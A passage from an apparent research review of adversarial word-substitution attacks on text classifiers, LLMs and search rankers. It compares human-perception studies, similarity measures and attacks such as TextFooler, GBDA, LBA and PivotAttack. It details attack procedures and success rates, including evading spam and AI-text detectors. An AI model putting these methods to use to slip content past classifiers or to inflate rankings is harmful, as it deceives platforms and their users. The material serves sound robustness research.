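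Many of the new words are also rare, which neither the perturbation rate nor WMD measures. In the news data, the words that TextFooler removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training texts, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. In the Yelp data, the medians were 4,240 and 19. A classifier learns little about words that are rare in its training data, which may help the attack, but such words can also strike a reader as odd. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

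Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in TextFooler's similarity limit for whole texts. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one rather than the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original and kept the limits the same, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

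They think the limits set by Morris and colleagues are too strict, because workers accepted some replacements with much lower similarity scores. The success rates of 5% to 14% may therefore leave out some attacks that readers would have accepted.

### What 378 readers noticed

In the largest of these studies with readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed the resulting texts to 378 adults. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words.

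Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They gave the sentiment of each text, judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

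Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, close to the 57% and 19% that Morris and colleagues found with other workers. Even if nobody could notice an attack's changes, readers would therefore still suspect about a fifth of the altered texts.

Participants found 52.4% of the changed words when they knew how many there were. Without that information, they found 45.3%, counting only texts they had called altered. The second figure is harder to interpret because participants could select as many words as they liked, and wrong guesses did not lower the score.

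The table below covers six of the nine attacks:

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Kuleshov (greedy search) | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Fast genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE (language-model suggestions) | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE (language-model suggestions) | 55.4% | 50.6% |

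Both failures from the 2018 samples recur here. BAE and CLARE choose words that fit the sentence, and they aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but readers recovered the original sentiment only slightly more often than chance. Like the changed rating, many of these texts read acceptably but have a different meaning. Kuleshov and TextFooler left the sentiment mostly intact, but almost two-thirds of their texts looked suspicious. The genetic algorithm has the best combination of preserved sentiment and low suspicion, but it could change at most 20% of the words, while the other attacks in the table could change up to 40%.

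TextFooler's 86% seems to contradict the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that only 4% of its texts are valid. Much of the difference comes from what readers were asked. A reader can still recognise a hostile review after several word changes have altered its meaning, so keeping the label is much easier than keeping the meaning. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, readers found the original sentiment in 69% of TextFooler's strongest texts. Keeping the label would not be enough for a spammer, who needs the recipient to understand the offer and act on it.

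#### The effect of the number of changed words

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether these judgements depended on how many words the attack had changed. Texts with more changed words aroused more suspicion, were less clear and preserved less of the original meaning. But the number of changed words had no significant linear relationship with whether readers gave the original label, or with the share of changed words they found.

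The perturbation rate is therefore some indication of whether a text will look wrong, but much less of whether its label has changed. This makes sense if a single well-placed word can reverse an opinion.

The study has the least evidence on the mildest attacks, which matter most here. Participants made 1,656 judgements of altered texts shown on their own. Of these, 120 were of texts in the lowest band, with up to 5% of words changed, and 452 were of texts in the highest, with up to 40%. The study also can't show how readers would react to one odd word in a 200-word review, because none of its texts was that long.

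Participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and the questionnaire included a question about it every time. Someone skimming reviews or email would probably notice less.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants saw fewer grammar errors in texts with more changed words, and that texts with errors aroused less suspicion. Both results are odd and may come from miscoded answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that there were no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the correct results would be the reverse, which is unsurprising.

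The figures for individual attacks fit this explanation. BERT-Attack has the lowest reported error rate when readers saw its texts alone (23.7%) and the highest when they looked for new errors next to the originals (55.4%). CLARE has the highest rate in the first case (53.8%) and the lowest in the second (16.4%). It would be unwise to conclude from this study that bad grammar makes a text look more human.

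### Newer measures and reversed meaning

Researchers now often replace WMD with measures that take whole sentences into account. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is used to measure shared meaning. BERTScore compares the texts word by word. A language model gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, and the score averages the similarity between each word and its closest match in the other text. BERTScore is therefore closely related to the relaxed WMD.

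Chiang and Lee tested a popular encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder, by replacing one to ten words in news articles, choosing only words that TextFooler had targeted. Antonyms lowered the similarity score by about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words as replacements, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. The score seems to depend mainly on how many words the texts share.

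Hauser and colleagues also found that readers rated BAE's replacements lower than BERT-Attack's, even though BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, give a striking pair of examples:

| Texts compared | BERTScore | Encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A project was "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" / "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations" | 0.96 | 0.82 |
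| A spam message / a rewritten version that asks the recipient to call the same number | 0.83 | 0.29 |

Both measures rate the contradictory pair as more similar than the spam message and its rewrite. The spam pair is an imperfect test, because the rewrite adds a change to the recipient's billing that the original doesn't mention, so it isn't a true paraphrase. But the scores for the contradictory pair are clearly wrong if the measures are meant to check meaning.

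A BERTScore above 0.8 can also be weak evidence that two texts have similar meanings. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for pairs of peer reviews written by people. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.840 and reviews of different papers averaged 0.847, so a score of about 0.85 may show only that both texts are peer reviews.

Lin and colleagues also attacked language models that review scientific papers, and they used BERTScore to check that the altered sentences kept their meaning. The average scores were 0.989 for TextFooler and 0.983 for BERT-Attack, and they describe most of the changes as faithful to the original. But one of their BERT-Attack examples changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the technical claim. A TextFooler example begins "The paragon can also be used", where the original has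 "model". The same two kinds of failure were thus still occurring seven years after "TahitiNut". The averages are not the scores of these two sentences, but the examples show that a high average does not rule out such failures.

Perplexity can catch improbable wording, but it doesn't compare the text with the original, so it can't detect a fluent change of meaning such as "7/10". Sultana and colleagues tested a perplexity detector on texts that a language model had rewritten to deceive a classifier. When set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, the detector missed at least 91% of the rewritten texts from their main attack because those texts were fluent.

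The remaining option is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. This allows for free rewriting, which word-by-word measures punish, and a capable model should not confuse success with failure. Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as judges, scoring similarity from 1 to 10, and found several kinds of error:

- Llama-3-70B gave high scores to spam rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.
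- For fake news, the judge sometimes accepted texts with invented scenarios.
- Rewritten hateful and toxic posts often passed although they had become less offensive.

The last error undermines the attack itself. If rewriting removes the insult from an insulting post, a classifier that no longer labels the post offensive may be correct.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same texts. For hateful posts rewritten by Llama-3-70B, the judge's average score was 7.7 out of 10, while the average encoder similarity was 0.10. Newer models are more capable than both judges and may make fewer such mistakes, but their scores also need to be checked against the judgments of human readers.

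### When a rough measure is good enough

A defender of WMD or the perturbation rate could accept all of this and reply that the measure only has to rank variants of one attack, such as FGVM at several noise scales, not guarantee that readers will notice nothing in a given text. An attacker or tester could then choose between the variants without paying readers to judge every setting.

There is good evidence that a measure can show which of two settings is milder on average, even if it is wrong about many individual texts. Across the 400 replacements that Hauser and colleagues showed in context, workers were clearly more likely to accept a replacement when word similarity was higher, and also when sentence similarity was higher. Morris and colleagues found that tightening the limits on TextFooler improved its ratings, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers grew more suspicious as the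 number of changed words rose.

The reply works less well for comparing attacks that use different replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread the texts from both BAE and Kuleshov over the same range of perturbation rates, up to 40%. Readers recovered the original label for 55% of one attack's texts and 87% of the other's, a gap that the number of changed words could not have predicted.

A good score on a measure is also weaker evidence that readers will notice nothing when the attack targets that measure. The stricter version of TextFooler shifted towards changes of verb form because they satisfied the similarity limit and the grammar checker missed them. An attack that minimised WMD would favour exactly those word pairs that the embeddings wrongly place close together.

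It makes sense to use WMD or the perturbation rate to narrow down the settings of a single attack, and then to show readers a sample of texts from the remaining settings. Readers should also see unaltered texts, because they will wrongly suspect some of them. They should say separately whether a text looks altered and what opinion it expresses, because "TahitiNut" makes a text look altered, while "7/10" changes its opinion.

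## How does the trade-off look for transformers and large language models?

Gong and colleagues attacked networks that looked up one fixed embedding for each word. Newer text classifiers are mostly transformers, such as BERT. Each layer of a transformer updates the vector at every position in the text using the vectors at the other positions. Large language models (LLMs) are much bigger transformers that generate text, and people can use them as classifiers by asking for a label.

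### What changes for the attacker

Transformers read text as tokens, which may be parts of words, so an attack can build a word from tokens and the classifier may then split that word differently. In one example from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), the attack chose "jui" and "cy", but the classifier split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". (The first author is not the Guo behind LBA.) Such mismatches affected only about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail.

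A transformer still starts from a table with one embedding per token, so an attacker can compute gradients there as before. But after the first layer, the vector for "fine" in "a fine film" differs from the one in "a parking fine", and replacing one word also changes the vectors at other positions. The distance between two embeddings in the table is therefore a less reliable guide to how a replacement affects later layers.

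LLMs also produce a different kind of output. They answer in words, which a program then maps to a class, as Sultana and colleagues describe. Many services return only this label, which can be ambiguous. In an example from *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM has to choose from six emotions, including joy, but answers "happy", which is not on the list. Wang and colleagues count any difference between the answers before and after the attack as a success, so a change from "joy" to "happy" would count.

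### A distribution in place of rounding

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues presented their attack, GBDA, as the first general-purpose gradient attack on transformers. Instead of adding noise to embeddings and rounding, GBDA keeps a list of probabilities for each position, one for every token in the vocabulary, and changes those. The classifier's input at that position is a weighted average of token embeddings:

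*e*(π) = π₁ · *e*(1) + π₂ · *e*(2) + … + π_V · *e*(*V*)

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary, πⱼ is the probability of token *j*, and *e*(*j*) is its embedding. If "good" has a probability of 0.9 and "decent" 0.1, the input is 0.9 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.1 times the embedding of "decent". This average varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient shows whether more weight on "decent" would help the attack.

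The attack has four steps:

1. Put most of the probability on the original tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the two starting values that the researchers used give each original token about 77% or 98%.
2. Add random noise to the scores behind the probabilities, so that most of the weight at each position tends to fall on one token. This technique, called Gumbel-softmax, imitates a random draw but still allows the attacker to compute gradients.
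3. Compute the loss on ten such noisy versions, adjust the probabilities to lower it, and repeat 100 times.
4. Draw real tokens from the final probabilities and run the classifier on the text. If the text fails to fool it, draw again, up to 100 times.

The fourth step replaces rounding. A drawn text can fail because the attacker optimised averages of tokens rather than actual tokens. If it does, the attacker can draw another, whereas rounding yields only one text.

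The loss that GBDA minimises has three parts:

ℓ + λ₁ · (improbability of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore)

The first part, ℓ, reaches zero when the classifier prefers a wrong label by a set margin. The second uses a language model to penalise odd wording, and the third penalises loss of similarity to the original. Raising the similarity weight λ₂ makes the changes milder, the opposite of raising the noise scale ε. In tests of the resulting texts on other classifiers, a higher λ₂ also meant that the attack needed more queries to reach the same accuracy.

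With full access to BERT, GBDA lowered the model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. The published results include the similarity between the original and altered texts but not the share of words changed, so they cannot be plotted on the same curve as those of FGSM or DeepFool.

In their examples, the fluency penalty made the altered text more readable but did not always preserve its meaning. Without the penalty, the attack turned "The European Commission" into "Thecom Commission". With it, the altered article was readable, but the accession talks with Turkey had become talks with Barcelona. In a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier no longer labeled the pair a contradiction. The change removes the negation,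 so the new label may well be correct.

### Starting from the wrong side of the boundary

An attacker who sees confidence scores can tell that a replacement has lowered the classifier's confidence from 99% to 80%. With labels alone, the answer is "positive" both times, and the attacker learns nothing until the label flips. Many label-only attacks therefore begin with a heavily changed text:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label is wrong.
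2. Put an original word back and query the classifier. Keep the restoration if the label is still wrong, and undo it otherwise.
3. Continue with the other changed words, then search for better replacements at the positions that remain.

The attack thus moves from a dense change to a sparse one, and it pays for each restoration with at least one query.

Restoring the original words one at a time may not leave the fewest changes. Suppose five replacements lower a classifier's score by 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the label stays wrong as long as the total exceeds 2.5. If the attacker undoes the two strongest replacements first, the total falls to 3, and undoing any of the other three would bring back the correct label. The text keeps three changed words when the two strongest replacements would have been enough, but finding that pair takes more queries.

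LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, tries to avoid this trap by sampling. At each step, it picks one of the positions changed at the start and proposes a synonym. It scores the proposal on how often changes at that position have accompanied a wrong label so far and on the quality of the text. Half of the quality score depends on how far the share of changed words has fallen, and the rest on similarity, grammar and fluency. LBA queries the classifier only if it accepts the proposal, and it can later return to any of the positions changed at the start.

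### More queries, fewer changed words

Guo, Zhong and colleagues took 500 texts from each of four datasets and set three query budgets for each. The table gives their results against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets, with LeapAttack, an earlier label-only method, for comparison.

| Dataset | Query budget | Success rate, both attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
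| MR (short film reviews) | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 23.6% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| AG's News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 15.8% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |

The two attacks have identical success rates because they use the same method to find the first mislabelled text and then only improve it. Both therefore succeed on the same texts, which makes the comparison fairer than most. LBA beats LeapAttack in every row. The table also shows that more queries make an attack subtler. On IMDB, LeapAttack changed less than half as many words with 1,000 queries as with 400.

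For the smallest budgets, Guo, Zhong and colleagues also plot the proportion of each attack's successful texts that stay within a given perturbation rate. Multiplying that proportion by the shared success rate gives the trade-off curve that other papers omit. LBA's curve lies above those of the other label-only attacks on all four datasets.

With 100 queries per article on AG's News, TextFooler changed only 6.3% of the words but succeeded on just 16.1% of the articles. Because of cases like this, Guo, Zhong and colleagues added a rule for comparisons with attacks that use confidence scores. They exclude an attack from the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below that of the others.

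The rule reduces the bias towards weak attacks but doesn't remove it. With 300 queries against a recurrent network on AG's News, TextFooler succeeded on 75.0% of texts and changed 14.8% of the words, while LBA succeeded on 87.5% and changed 14.9%. TextFooler stays in the comparison and appears very slightly subtler, but its lower success rate could easily explain the difference.

LBA also attacked three LLMs, with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp:

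| Classifier | MR, success rate | MR, words changed | Yelp, success rate | Yelp, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

Attacks on the model listed as GPT-4o were weaker and more visible than attacks on BERT, though the version name given belongs to the smaller GPT-4o mini. On Yelp, where reviews average 152 words, a rate of 22.3% means about 34 changed words, which any reader would notice. With only 200 queries, an attack can restore few of the original words in such a long text, so more queries would probably lower that number.

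The wording could be odd even at low perturbation rates. LBA changed two words in a favourable restaurant review, turning "top notch" into "top buttocks", and LLaMA 2 labelled the review negative.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Guo, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts made to fool BERT with the smallest budgets, and to judge whether it fully understood them. Its labels matched the true ones for 94.7% of LBA's Yelp texts, compared with 98.4% of the originals, but for only 66.2% of LBA's MR texts, compared with 91.5% of the originals. It rated 68% of the IMDB texts as fully understood, but 16% of the AG's News texts.

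Word replacements can fool GPT-4o too, so a wrong answer in the label test may mean either that the text's meaning changed or that the attack transferred from BERT to GPT-4o. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's middle-budget texts from each of two datasets, and were right on 70.4% for MR and 90.6% for IMDB. Those figures are close to GPT-4o's, which suggests that most of the loss on MR comes from changes in meaning.

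### Starting from the original text

*PivotAttack* (2026) describes a label-only attack that works in the opposite direction, starting from the unaltered text. It looks for a small group of words, called a pivot set, that is enough to keep the label unchanged. To test a group, the attack keeps those words, hides others at random and checks how often the label stays the same. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the pivot words with close neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings.

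With 100 queries per text, the attack had these success rates and perturbation rates:

| Classifier | Yelp | MR | Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7%, 1.0% | 47.5%, 5.9% | 39.7%, 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), zero-shot | 39.8%, 0.6% | 62.2%, 4.8% | 88.7%, 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), zero-shot | 16.1%, 1.0% | 44.1%, 6.4% | 93.5%, 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), fine-tuned | 3.9%, 1.6% | 32.1%, 6.4% | 46.2%, 1.2% |

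A zero-shot model classifies from instructions alone, while a fine-tuned one has had extra training on the task. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 by about 12 percentage points on both sets of reviews. Both LLMs are very small by current standards.

The high attack success rates on Yahoo mostly reflect poor classifiers. Before the attack, the zero-shot models labelled only 19.6% and 23.7% of the questions correctly, with ten topics to choose from. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any edit. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 labelled 64.0% of the questions correctly, and the success rate against it was half as high.

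The choice of pivot words also mattered less than the attack's design suggests. Against a recurrent network, replacing the pivot set with random words lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR, with almost no change in the perturbation rate. One reason may be that the search settings are loose. With the published values, the search guarantees only a probability of at least 15% that the chosen group of words scores within 0.9 of the best group on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out almost nothing.

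It would be tempting to compare LBA and PivotAttack directly, since both attacked BERT on MR with 100 queries. LBA succeeded on 93.6% of texts and changed 12.4% of the words, and PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% and changed 5.9%. But the two teams also tested LeapAttack under the same conditions, with very different results:

| LeapAttack on MR, BERT, 100 queries | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
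| Guo, Zhong and colleagues | 93.6% | 17.0% |
| *PivotAttack* | 37.6% | 5.0% |

A limit on changed words is the most likely explanation. *PivotAttack* used a perturbation budget with a base rate of 10%, which would turn LeapAttack's most heavily changed texts into failures. The two sets of results therefore probably come from different parts of the trade-off curve, and they don't show which attack is better at a given limit.

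### One word in a ranking

Some of the highest success rates for tiny edits come from attacks on search engines. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) attacked neural rankers, models that score each document's relevance to a search query and sort them by score. The attacker wants to move one document up the list.

The attack first averages the embeddings of the words in the query and finds the vocabulary word closest to that average. It then uses the ranker's gradient to pick 20 promising positions in the document, tries inserting the word at each, and keeps the position that gives the highest score. Karmakar and colleagues compared this with PRADA, an earlier attack that replaces many words, and gave both attacks full access to the ranker:

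| Ranker and query set | One word: success, tokens changed | PRADA: success, tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 91.0%, 1.5% | 96.7%, 12.3% |
| BERT, 2020 | 87.1%, 1.5% | 97.7%, 13.8% |
| monoT5, 2019 | 65.2%, 1.2% | 69.8%, 9.7% |
| monoT5, 2020 | 59.5%, 1.1% | 59.6%, 3.6% |

PRADA is slightly stronger in every row but changes three to ten times as many tokens. In the last row, the extra changes made the attack almost no stronger.

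These rates are not comparable with success rates against classifiers, because any rise in rank counts as a success, even from 57th place to 56th. A document in a crowded ranking may need only a slightly higher score to overtake its neighbour, whereas a classifier's label changes only when the text crosses a decision boundary, which may be far away. Karmakar and colleagues found that documents between about 40th and 80th place were the easiest to promote, and they excluded the top ten, which have little room to rise. Against the BERT ranker in 2019, the average gain was 13 places.

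The inserted word is also evidence of relevance, so an old-fashioned search engine that counts matching words would promote the document too. Adding a query word is more like adding "excellent" to a film review than swapping one neutral word for another, so the ranker may be responding partly to a real change in the text.

### Newer models and word substitution

Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by replacing words with synonyms. One task was to classify texts by six emotions, and the other by five levels of sentiment. They first collected the model's labels for 50 texts, grouped the results into three broad clusters, and trained a small substitute classifier on them. They then attacked the substitute and sent the altered texts to the LLM.

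| Task | Altered texts tried | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Emotions | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% |
| Sentiment levels | 1 | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| Sentiment levels | 5 | 56.1% | 80.7% |

The newer model was easier to fool in all four rows. However, success is easy on these tasks, since a shift from "positive" to "very positive" counts. LLMs can also label the same text differently from one run to the next, and trying five texts makes such chance changes more likely. Asking GPT-4o to paraphrase each text before classification lowered the single-text success rate on the emotion task to 21.4% for GPT-4o and 36.0% for GPT-4.1.

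A stricter test gives much lower figures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, studied typed decision models, language models that return a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale instead of text. They attacked only decisions that the model first got right, and used other language models to discard edits that changed the correct answer. They searched for edits against Jev, the best-known of these models, and sent the same edits to eight open models:

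| Edit | Correct decisions flipped, Jev | Correct decisions flipped, open models |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Paraphrase of one segment | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |

Sending the unaltered questions again produced wrong answers only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains very little of this. The figures for the open models are lower limits, because nobody searched for edits against them directly. Successful synonym attacks on Jev took a median of 109 queries, and successful character attacks took 578.

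Stricter rules about what counts as a valid attack could explain most of the apparent improvement in newer models' resistance to word substitution, so it is too early to conclude that they withstand it better. The review discarded 31% of the synonym edits, which would have inflated the success rate if kept. Jev's 9.1% is also within the 5% to 14% range that TextFooler achieved against much older classifiers under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues.

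Some classifiers are hard to fool with a sparse attack. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports attacks on a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. A greedy search found no word replacements worth making in 49 of 50 texts, which suggests that the evidence for the label is spread over the whole text. The search may also have stopped too early, because when the detector is almost certain, one replacement may hardly change its score even if many together would. Replacing letters with lookalike characters evaded the detector in 41% of texts, but in only 2% after a filter converted the lookalikes back to ordinary letters.

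### What replaced word mover's distance

Some studies still report the perturbation rate. *PivotAttack* and Guo, Zhong and colleagues report it for words, and Karmakar and colleagues for tokens. None of the studies of transformers and LLMs described here reports word mover's distance (WMD). Most measure similarity with a sentence encoder instead, and Hu and colleagues use language models to check whether the correct answer is still the same.

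Replacing the count of changed words with an encoder's similarity score can make attacks harder to tell apart. On Yelp, *PivotAttack* reports similarity scores between 99.3% and 99.5% for six attacks whose perturbation rates range from 1.0% to 3.4%.

Attacks still use distances between fixed word embeddings, but now mainly to choose replacements. PivotAttack, for example, limits its candidates to the 50 nearest neighbours of each word.

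Insertions are one case where WMD would provide information that a count of changed words does not, as Gong and colleagues expected. Inserting a word into a text of *L* words gives a WMD equal to the new word's average distance from the existing words, divided by *L* + 1. Inserting an off-topic word would therefore give a higher WMD than inserting a related one, although both add one word.
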